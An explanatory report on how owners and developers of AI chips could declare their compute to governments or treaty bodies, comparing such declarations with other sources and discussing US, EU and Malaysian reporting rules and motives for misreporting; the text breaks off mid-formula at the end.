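# Self-reporting of AI compute by chip owners and developers, and how its reliability compares with intelligence and whistleblowing

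## What do governments need to know about AI compute, and who could tell them?

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI systems, or the amount of calculation they do with those chips. A self-report of compute is a statement about it by the party that owns, sells, operates or uses the chips, and a declaration is a self-report made formally to an authority or a treaty body. Governments already use such information for export controls, and they would need far more of it if they agreed on international limits for the most powerful AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how states might check such an agreement. Its scheme begins by requiring owners and large users of chips to declare their chips and how they use them. Since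 an owner can leave things out or misstate them, a government would also want sources that the owner does not control.

### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the large volume of simple arithmetic that AI models require. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), but Google, Amazon and Huawei also have their own chips. A cluster is a set of AI chips under one controller, and a data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters. Neither term has a fixed boundary. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates of the world's AI hardware, treats several buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. Baker and colleagues use "cluster" more broadly, for any large stock of chips that a single entity controls, even if the chips are in many places.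 The list an owner submits would therefore depend on whether it had to declare data centres or clusters.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), developers had used about 10²⁵ FLOP to train the most powerful systems as of 2024. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for such work, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If it sustains 40% of that in practice, one H100 would need 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or nearly 800 years, to train such a system, and 10,000 of them would need about 29 days. The scale has since grown,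 and Baker and colleagues estimate that the most advanced development used on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together and join them with very fast links. That concentration is a large part of why compute looks trackable, but it may not last once governments start monitoring it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants states to halt the race towards more powerful AI. Its *Summary* warns that watching only the largest sites would give a cheat reason to spread a training run over many smaller ones.

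Chips differ a good deal in speed, so a simple count can mislead, and compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents instead. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100 and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is better for taking inventory than for predicting what a fleet can do, because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. An analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page takes those factors into account and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

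US export-control law uses its own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers in those operations. An H100 has a TPP of about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, and regulators can add up the TPP of all the chips in a data centre. A US rule of November 2026 uses this total. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies from China and certain other places, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Twelve million TPP is the peak capacity of about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre on Epoch's list, has a capacity of about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, almost two thousand times as much.

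### Four questions about the chips

A government may want to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, who controls them and what they compute. The answers come from quite different evidence, although people often treat these as a single question about how much compute a country has.

The number of chips is the easiest to estimate, because few companies make them and the largest sellers publish accounts. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Such totals soon go out of date, since the computing power that chipmakers sell in a quarter doubles about every nine months, by Epoch AI's estimate.

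Location is harder to establish, especially down to the building. Customs records allow a rough division by country. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The map described on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute between them. An outsider relying on that map would not have known which buildings held the rest. That compute is not necessarily secret, since much of it may be in ordinary sites that nobody has yet studied.

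Control of compute has at least two layers, ownership and use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the heaviest users, own very little hardware and rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products. Google presumably does know, which is the clearest reason to ask it.

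If a dealer buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in one country and smuggles them into another, Nvidia's sales figures still include them, so the world total is correct, but the recorded location and owner are wrong. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its standard figure for China and estimates them separately.

Public evidence is weakest on what the chips compute. MIRI points out that most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one, so counting chips cannot verify an owner's claim to use a site only for inference (running existing models for customers). The count only limits how much training the owner could have done. On the assumptions above, ten thousand H100s could have done 10²⁵ FLOP of training last month, or they could have spent the month answering users' questions. Some coarse information is public. For example, Epoch AI thinks, based on reported figures, that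 OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and the combined total for research and training. A regulator could not use that split to determine whether any single training run went over a limit.

### The possible sources, and what would make one reliable

The owner, operator and customer each know part of the answer to all four questions, and a self-report draws directly on that knowledge. Third-party records come from businesses and agencies that deal with the owner for their own reasons, such as suppliers, customs offices, lenders and power companies. Intelligence services can photograph sites from satellites, intercept communications, break into networks or recruit informants. Whistleblowers are insiders who disclose wrongdoing to an authority, a foreign body or the public. Wasil and colleagues use "national technical means" for anything a state can do without the other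 side's permission, so they include whistleblowers, customs data and financial records as well as satellites. In arms control, the phrase usually covers only a state's own remote collection. That narrower sense is more useful here because whistleblowers choose whether to speak, and may be mistaken or have a grudge.

Whether a statement is a self-report or a third-party record depends on whose conduct is in question. Nvidia's revenue figures are a self-report about its own sales, but they are a third-party record when used to check a buyer's declaration of how many chips it holds. Much of what the public knows about AI compute, including most of the estimates above, ultimately rests on such statements by sellers and users.

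A source's reliability depends partly on correctness (what it reports is true) and completeness (it covers everything it should). Baker and colleagues ask for both in a declaration. If an owner with 10,000 H100s truthfully declares the 8,000 at one site but omits the 2,000 at another, the report is correct but incomplete. Inspectors could visit the first site every week, count each chip and find no error. The omission is significant because, at the rate assumed earlier, 2,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 145 days.

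Wasil and colleagues want warning that is "early" as well as "reliable", meaning that states should learn of a breach before the violator gains any meaningful advantage from it. In the example, states would need to learn of the owner's second site well within those 145 days. Even honest records can be mistimed by much of that period. Chip sellers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that installation in a data centre can take weeks or months more. A sales record may therefore come before the chips start work, while an annual declaration would come well after.

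Finally, a government may need to show its information to others. An agency that learned of the 2,000 chips from an intercepted call could be quite sure of them but unable to convince treaty partners without revealing how it listened. Baker and colleagues list this as a drawback of national intelligence, whose evidence is "harder for third parties to verify". A supplier's invoice is much easier to share. No source does well on all of these criteria.

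### Checking what an owner declares, and finding what it does not

Baker and colleagues, like other writers on verification, divide the work into two tasks. One is to verify that the *declared* uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and the other is to verify that there are no *undeclared* uses. Together, these would show that all large-scale use complies. "Large-scale" here means roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and the scheme does not try to cover smaller uses.

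Each task has two parts. Suppose the owner with two sites is bound by a treaty that requires a safety test for every model above a certain size. Its declared uses raise two problems. It might file a false account of a training run at the declared site, so inspectors need to establish that it trained the model it claims, with the data and code it claims. It might also give an accurate account of a model that breaks the rule, and hope that nobody notices the missing test. Undeclared uses raise two more problems. The owner might run an extra job on the 8,000 declared chips and leave it out of the logs. Or it might use chips it never declared, such as the missing 2,000. Undeclared chips could be in a corner of a known data centre or in a building that isn't on any list.

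A cheat needs only one of these routes, so Baker and colleagues argue that the whole regime's chance of detecting a violation is about equal to the chance at its weakest part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would catch a false training record 90% of the time but find an unlisted building only 20% of the time. A careful violator would choose the building, and the regime's chance of detection would be about 20%. But they note that a hidden site may cost so much that the violator prefers a riskier route, and that several small violations, each below the threshold, might add up to a large one. To address the second problem, they propose leaving a margin by setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the level that the treaty is meant to catch.

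Other authors divide the problem slightly differently. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres, and by their definition an openly declared data centre could be unauthorised because it is too big. MIRI separates tracking where chips are from verifying that tracked chips are not doing large-scale training. It recommends tracking chips more than buildings, because many data centres train no AI and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through very few firms. The distinction between declared and undeclared compute fits self-reports best, because it depends on what the owner has put in writing. An inspector can check a declaration line by line, but the first sign of an undeclared site has to come from another source, such as a shipping record showing that 10,000 chips were delivered.

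Declaring chip ownership would also expose less sensitive information than declaring chip use. Under the scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues, a declaration of ownership would cover large clusters and comparable stocks of scattered chips, which is sensitive information but of limited direct use to a competitor. A declaration of use would include an AI company's most valuable property: its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code. Baker and colleagues would therefore have companies submit this declaration only through technology that lets inspectors run agreed tests without seeing the contents.

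## How would owners and developers report their compute?

A single AI site can involve four companies, and often none of them could complete a report on it alone. The chip owner buys the chips and keeps the invoices. The data-centre operator runs the building and supplies power and cooling. A cloud tenant rents computing capacity and sometimes sublets it, and a model developer decides what the chips compute. Google fills nearly all these roles. OpenAI, which rents almost all its compute, knows its own training runs in detail but would probably have to ask its cloud suppliers for a chip's serial number.

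### Who knows what at a shared site

Many data-centre operators only rent out space, in an arrangement called colocation, and their customers install their own servers. These operators can count the cabinets each customer occupies and meter the electricity, but they can't log in to the machines. They could tell from the meter that a customer's chips had run at full power for a month, but not what the chips had computed.

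A cloud company that owns the chips assigns them to customers' accounts, bills for the hours used and can measure traffic between machines. It usually cannot see the customer's code and data, which customers expect it to keep private. Only the developer can report first-hand how large a training run is and what it is for.

Resellers and foreign subsidiaries make the user even harder to identify. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how US rules in the mid-2020s barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but appeared to let them rent time on the same chips elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of those chips. An owner in Malaysia could have accurately reported the number and address of its chips without identifying the Chinese company using them. A report therefore needs separate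 entries for the customer who signs the contract and the party that benefits from the computing. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) also tells companies to ask about both.

Operators who must account for how their tenants use compute mostly have to ask the tenants. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the US rule described below, advises data-centre owners to obtain "use-case representations", written statements from customers about what they do with the compute, including any model training. If an operator passes such a statement to a regulator without checking it, the regulator receives the tenant's self-report under the operator's name, and it is no more reliable than if the tenant had sent it directly.

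### A declaration for a 5,000-chip site

Suppose that Alder Cloud owns 5,000 H100s in a building run by Birch Data Centres, and rents most of them to a developer called Cedar Labs. All three companies are invented. The table combines the kinds of information covered by the laws and proposals in this section, and shows who would know each item without having to ask. No existing law requires all of this information.

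| Field | Sample entry | Who knows it at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Position on 31 March | Alder |
| Owner and ultimate parent | Alder Cloud; Alder Holdings | Alder |
| Site and operator | Building 2, address and coordinates; Birch Data Centres | Birch |
| Chip model and number | Nvidia H100: 4,960 installed in 620 servers, 40 spares in storage | Alder |
| Serial numbers | Annex with 5,000 entries | Alder and Nvidia |
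| Capacity | 5,000 H100-equivalents; 79.2 million TPP | Follows from model and number |
| Changes since last report | 24 chips received, 8 faulty chips returned to the maker | Alder |
| Power | 7 MW for computing equipment, 9 MW for the whole site | Birch |
| Tenants | Cedar Labs, 4,000 chips; other customers, 960 chips (list attached) | Alder |
| Use | Cedar: training. Others: mainly inference | The tenants |
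| Planned training runs | One from 10 April, lasting 29 days, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Cedar |

Several entries constrain one another. At 40% of peak speed, 4,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which over 29 days comes to the declared 4 × 10²⁴. Cedar could also calculate the total from the size of the model and its training data, because training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 67 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 6.7 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The power figure is also consistent with the number of chips, since an eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kW. An owner who wanted to understate the fleet would have to alter several of these entries together, and might need the cooperation of Birch, which controls the meter.

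Listing serial numbers makes false declarations easier to detect than reporting only a total. With only a total, Alder could move the same thousand chips between two buildings and declare them at either, or sell a batch and keep it on the books. With a list, an authority can notice one chip in two declarations and trace it back to the first buyer. The list's value depends on the identifiers being hard to remove or copy, because an owner could otherwise put copied numbers on worthless boards and send the real chips elsewhere. The form also has a place for spares and returns, because without one, honest owners would constantly show small shortfalls and a dishonest owner's shortfall would be harder to notice.

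The entries also need different timetables. Ownership changes slowly enough to report quarterly or at each sale. Training runs can be much faster. All 5,000 chips together would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days, so Cedar could finish six runs of that size between two annual reports. Declaring a planned run is useful to a regulator only if the developer does so before the run starts. Rentals are the hardest to schedule because customers can rent chips by the hour, and if every rental had to be reported, the few large ones that matter would be hard to find.

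A reporting scheme must also specify who reads the declaration. If Alder files only with its own government, other states have to trust that government's summary. An AI treaty could copy nuclear safeguards, under which states keep their own accounts of nuclear material and report them to the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the register were public, competitors and neighbours might notice an undeclared building, but thieves and military planners would also get a list of addresses. Alder and Birch could probably accept publication of a rounded total for the site. The tenants' names and Cedar's training plans would need much stronger protection, such as the confidential tests that Baker and colleagues propose.

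### Voluntary registers and disclosures

An international non-profit could start a register of chips and their owners without waiting for a treaty. The chipmaker would enter each chip's identifier at manufacture. Buyers would have to confirm each sale, perhaps within a week, so that a seller could not claim to have sold chips to someone who never received them. Buyers would also name the people who ultimately control them, which would make shell companies less useful. Cloud companies would record large rentals, and owners would report chips that had broken down or gone missing. The register would stop actively tracking chips sold in small purchases to individuals, such as gamers, but would keep an order reference in case one turned up in a large cluster.

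Nobody has to take part, and a refundable deposit is one possible remedy for that weakness. The maker would pay, say, 5% of a chip's price into a fund, and the registered owner would get it back in five yearly instalments. For a $30,000 chip that is $1,500, or $300 a year, and for Alder's whole fleet it is $7.5 million. A busy finance department would keep its entries up to date for that money, but a company with a serious reason to hide chips would write it off as a 5% surcharge. The few large chipmakers would also have to agree to collect the deposit.

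Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check developers' training records that relies on a directory of chip owners. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run, and an inspector would recompute parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. This works only for chips the inspector already knows about, so Shavit also needs a directory of which chips exist and who owns them, so that the inspector can ask the right companies for logs. Owners could join the directory voluntarily at first, but the scheme couldn't support a claim about *all* of a developer's training until the directory was complete.

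Governments could also volunteer information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The countries would reach the full treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. As a natural measure of this kind, the United States and China could voluntarily disclose their national chip totals. Each government could compare the other's figure with its own estimate, and the two would have to agree on a unit and a cut-off size, which they would need for a treaty anyway.

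Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary submission of chips for monitoring could give enough assurance, because some owners would refuse. They also expect that, even where owners took part, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. This second problem is harder to solve, because even an accurate total could fail to persuade the other side, which could not check whether anything was left out.

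### The mandatory version in the MIRI draft

The full draft would instead prohibit any concentration of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and it lists mandatory reporting as one way to find existing chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Two eight-chip H100 servers would therefore be just within the limit, and adding a third in the same building would exceed it. Scher and colleagues wanted a threshold high enough not to affect private individuals, but low enough to make it hard to spread a large training run over many small, unmonitored clusters. University departments and quite small companies would still have to report.

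Under a separate rule, the state responsible for a developer would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP to the treaty's technical body before the run began. The body would share information about the run with the United States and China. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the technical body would see the data under supervision, with a log of who had looked at what, and inspectors could not take away any data or storage devices. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The draft would also require developers to report either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that they could not halve the figure by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

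The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Cedar's run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and declaring it would amount to a confession. An authority therefore couldn't rely on the form to reveal deliberate violations, since a developer who intended to break the ban would leave the run out.

The two thresholds also leave a small gap, because a set of chips too small to be monitored can still do training that must be reported. At 40% of peak speed, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored set of that size is little use for prohibited training. The same chips would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which reporting begins, in about 18 days. The technical body would depend on the owner to report such runs honestly, or on somebody else to notice them.

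### American reporting rules that came and went

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the closest the United States has come to a national compute declaration. It required companies developing, or intending to develop, very large models to tell the government about their training activities, their safety tests and who held the model weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a co-located cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

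A cluster at that threshold contained about 100,000 H100s counting 16-bit operations, or about 50,000 counting 8-bit operations. Alder could have owned ten sites like the one in the table, in ten cities, without reporting any of them. The order was designed to show the government the very largest clusters, so it would have been a poor basis for a national inventory.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, proposed a rule to make these reporting duties regular. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any covered activity, including plans for the next six months, and then had 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds. The notice of plans was the most useful part, because the government could have learned of a large run before it began.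 The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel industry to supply information but restricts its power to publish it.

Commerce had also proposed, in January 2024, that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The cloud companies would have had to report this even though only the customer may know what it is training. Commerce finalised neither proposal before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers must publish safety frameworks, but it does not require them to provide an inventory of chips.

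### Two European reports that do not meet

The EU asks model developers about training compute and data-centre operators about energy, under separate laws. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of knowing that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Officials who receive it must protect trade secrets.

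Developers calculate the figure themselves. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they can base their estimate on either the hardware or the model's size and data, the two methods used for Cedar above, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is sensible for a large engineering project, but it means a developer could cross the threshold without notifying anyone, by estimating 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵.

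Cedar's run, at 4 × 10²⁴, would not require notification. Even a developer that did notify would not have to declare how many chips it owned or rented. A company that trained a model for its own research and never offered it in the EU might not have to notify at all. The notification is in effect a declaration about a product, so it would be of little help in finding out where Europe's AI chips are.

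The data-centre database comes from the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and a delegated regulation of 2024. Owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment report every year on location, installed power, electricity and water consumption, waste heat and renewable energy. Servers for about 400 H100s would reach 500 kW, so this threshold is much lower than those in the executive order, and Birch's building would easily exceed it. Birch would report the 7 MW, but the form has no entry for the number of AI chips, their serial numbers or Cedar's training plans. The operator of a data centre full of ordinary web servers could report much the same energy figures. The public sees only aggregated data, and the law keeps figures for individual data centres confidential.

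Although these questions were fairly modest, only about a third of the data centres that should have reported did so in the first round, due in September 2024, according to a 2025 technical report for the Commission. That share is an estimate, because nobody had a full list of the data centres to which the duty applied. Some operators may have had innocent reasons for not reporting, such as late national legislation, and the missing two-thirds of sites need not hold two-thirds of the computing capacity. But if a compute declaration had a similar response rate, a missing report would be very weak evidence that a particular owner was hiding something, and inspectors would not have the resources to visit every owner who failed to report.

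### The American export rule of November 2026

The newest reporting duties come from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while still open to public comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the end of the comment period, so details may change. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence". The licence requirement above 12 million TPP applies when a supplier knows that a data centre serves companies from China or another restricted country on that scale.

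The only regular report in the rule concerns shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers likely places for buyers to divert chips. Exports to these countries now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In that case the exporter files a report instead, by the first business day of the month after the transaction. According to National Law Review (2026), the report has to include:

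- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the destination and any additional end users
- the export-control classification, product name and stock number
- the TPP, quantity and transaction date

If Alder were an American company and the site in the table were in Malaysia, its supplier's report would cover most of the upper half of the table. It would lack the serial numbers, power and planned training runs. The report would be a third-party record of Alder's holdings, useful for checking anything Alder later declares. But it would cover only the supplier's transaction. The rule would apply again to a later sale or transfer within Malaysia, though anyone who moved the chips illegally would be unlikely to report it.

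The other half of the rule requires exporters to obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them. Holland & Knight explain that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the government will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot safely avoid asking. Data centres have a strong commercial reason to answer, because they could lose their supply of chips if they refuse. These checks create records more than reports, since the exporter must be able to produce the answers for the government but does not submit them every month.

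Suppose Cedar had a Chinese parent company. Its 4,000 chips provide about 63 million TPP, well above the threshold, so supplying them would require a licence. If it rented only 757 chips, it would stay just below 12 million TPP and would need over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. It might also rent from several operators at once. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether theirs would count as linked. But if unconnected companies each rented Cedar 700 chips, they might never learn of one another. If Cedar then used their sites together for a single training run, the sites could become linked, but Cedar would be best placed to know that.

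Reporting similarly depends on the tenant when a data centre's use changes after delivery. A data centre that starts providing restricted computing after delivery needs authorisation at that point, and suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this in writing. Data centres that already provided it when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Their applications could help the US government see how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, but only where operators realise that the rule applies to them and apply.

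One exception requires something close to a declaration of use. Compute used "exclusively" for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, needs no licence if the supplier reports the customer, the total TPP and the checks it carried out. Systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. Katten warn that the introduction to the rule appears to contradict this exception, because it would let such operators continue for 90 days and then require a licence. A customer could also use the same chips to train a language model at other times, and the supplier would be relying on the customer to report the change.

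The government also uses the rule to encourage companies to voluntarily disclose past violations of an older control. It now maintains that this control already covered data centres where a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than 50% of the compute. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past arrangements "contestable", and Katten advise companies to speak to a lawyer before they disclose anything. A company that disagrees with the government's reading of the older control has little reason to report itself.

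Export rules also require some reporting further up the supply chain. According to ArentFox Schiff, earlier rules for chip factories required certain chip designers to agree to give information to the factory, which then had to report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. All these duties apply to goods and services that cross borders, so a site in Virginia that an American company owns and rents to American developers would generate no monthly report under the November rule, even though the United States has more AI compute than any other country.

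### Malaysia's planned disclosure

A country that hosts imported chips could also collect reports. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required anyone who exports or trans-ships American high-performance AI chips to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Together, these requirements could help officials count the chips entering and leaving the country.

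GPU imports and power use are a good combination for a simple declaration. If Birch were in Malaysia and disclosed the arrival of 5,000 H100s but used only 2 MW, officials would have reason to ask whether some of the chips were idle, still in boxes or somewhere else. They could also compare the import figure with the American exporter's monthly report for the same shipment. This declaration would leave out the tenants, their parent companies and their training runs. It would also miss chips smuggled in under another description, unless their electricity use revealed them.

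## Why would an owner or developer misreport?

An operator in Malaysia that had smuggled in chips would have an obvious reason to leave them off its import declaration. Other motives are less obvious, and some lead owners to report more chips than they have. An inspector needs to know whether an owner is likely to underreport or overreport, because a search for undeclared chips will not reveal that some declared chips don't exist.

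### Reasons to report too little

Any rule with a threshold rewards owners who appear to be under it. If Cedar Labs had a Chinese parent, both it and Alder Cloud would gain from paperwork that put Cedar's rented capacity below the American licence threshold. A developer close to the EU's training threshold would prefer whichever estimation method gave the lower figure.

National caps give the same motive to all of a country's buyers. An American rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has since rescinded, would have limited most countries to 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would not have counted towards the cap and would have needed only a notification, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. Thirty connected buyers could each have placed such an order and together brought in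 51,000 chips on top of the cap, slightly more than the cap itself allowed, if nobody noticed the connection. They could have reported every chip truthfully and misstated only who owned it.

Owners may also fear that chips they report now could later be confiscated. An owner who expected a treaty like the MIRI draft, which bans unmonitored clusters, and wanted to hide chips from it would need to start under-reporting well before the treaty arrived, because inspectors could compare the owner's treaty declaration with its earlier reports.

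An owner that breaks no rule may still misreport to protect trade secrets. A competitor who learned that Cedar had booked 4,000 chips for 29 days from 10 April could estimate the size of Cedar's next model and roughly when it would appear. Some operators may also host work for an army or intelligence agency, and the law may forbid them to mention it.

### Reasons to report too much

Companies that are raising money are inclined to overstate their compute. A start-up can count chips it has ordered but not received, or capacity it only has an option to rent. A large fleet also helps to attract customers and researchers, and might discourage a rival from entering the race. Governments have similar reasons to exaggerate a national programme. Such claims usually appear in press releases rather than formal declarations, but outside estimates of AI compute rely partly on company disclosures, so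 an exaggeration can end up in figures that look independent.

A treaty could also give owners a reason to overreport. Suppose states agreed to cut their chip holdings by 20% from the totals they first declared. An owner with 10,000 chips could declare 12,500, then report a cut to 10,000 without giving up any chips.

Overstating an innocent use can also conceal a forbidden one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A cheat would pad the legitimate entries. If Cedar reported its chip count correctly but claimed that its chatbot service needed 4,000 H100s when it needed only 3,000, the other 1,000 could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, the threshold at which the MIRI draft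 bans training.

### Honest mistakes

A company could misreport even the speed of an H100 by accident. The chip's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, and Nvidia's data sheets double both figures by assuming sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. A clerk could therefore enter any of three numbers, the largest four times the smallest. The reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have removed part of the ambiguity by specifying the theoretical maximum "without sparsity" (Sheppard Mullin, *Commerce Takes On AI*, 2024).

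Owners and tenants can count the same chips twice. If Alder declares the 5,000 H100s it owns and Cedar declares the 4,000 of them it rents, a careless official could count 9,000 chips instead of 5,000. Broken and idle chips cause smaller discrepancies, because one company may leave out a faulty server that another would include until it goes back to the manufacturer. Growth causes larger discrepancies, because reports go out of date. If an owner's fleet doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates worldwide sales of computing power do, a three-month-old figure would be about 21% too low.

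Mistakes about the law can last for years. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch sold the Chinese company Huawei about $72 million of sensors and software between 2020 and 2024 without American licences (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*). American rules covered the goods, although Bosch made them entirely outside the United States, because of the technology behind the equipment in the factories. Bosch's export-control team in the United States had two employees, and staff overlooked several warnings from other companies. American authorities treated the violations as unintentional.

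AI companies face similar uncertainty. American officials had previously advised that "providing computational capacity" fell outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but the November 2026 rule departs from that advice. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice may have kept no record of its tenants' parent companies, and would now have to reconstruct one.

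Honest errors should fall in both directions, so a run of errors that all favour the owner is suspicious. A single error is much harder to interpret, and someone who lied can claim to have confused the units. Precise definitions would help honest staff report accurately and help inspectors by leaving liars with fewer excuses.

### When a state reports on itself

A firm reports to a government that can fine it, search its offices and prosecute its managers. Nobody has comparable powers over a state that declares its own programme to a treaty body. The state may also control the customs records and power companies that could reveal a false declaration. Scher and Thiergart design their verification methods for this case, and assume that attempts to evade them will come from "well-resourced state actors".

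A state may also hide compute for security reasons, even when it is well within a treaty's limits. It may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less safe, which Harack, Trager and colleagues call the "transparency-security tradeoff" in *Verification for International AI Governance*. For example, it might omit an intelligence agency's cluster because the entry would help an enemy target it with missiles or hacking. If the other side later found the cluster, the omission would look exactly like a violation.

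When a firm reports through its government, a false national declaration could mean that the firm deceived the government or that the government told the firm what to write. Countries that host foreign-owned data centres also have mixed motives. The US Commerce Department said in November 2026 that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA. That gives host countries a reason to police their data centres, but also a reason to keep quiet about any evasion they find.

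### When the truth pays

Suppose that an owner would gain G by hiding some chips, that it would pay a penalty F if caught, and that the probability of being caught is p. If the owner cares only about expected money, reporting truthfully pays when

p × F > G

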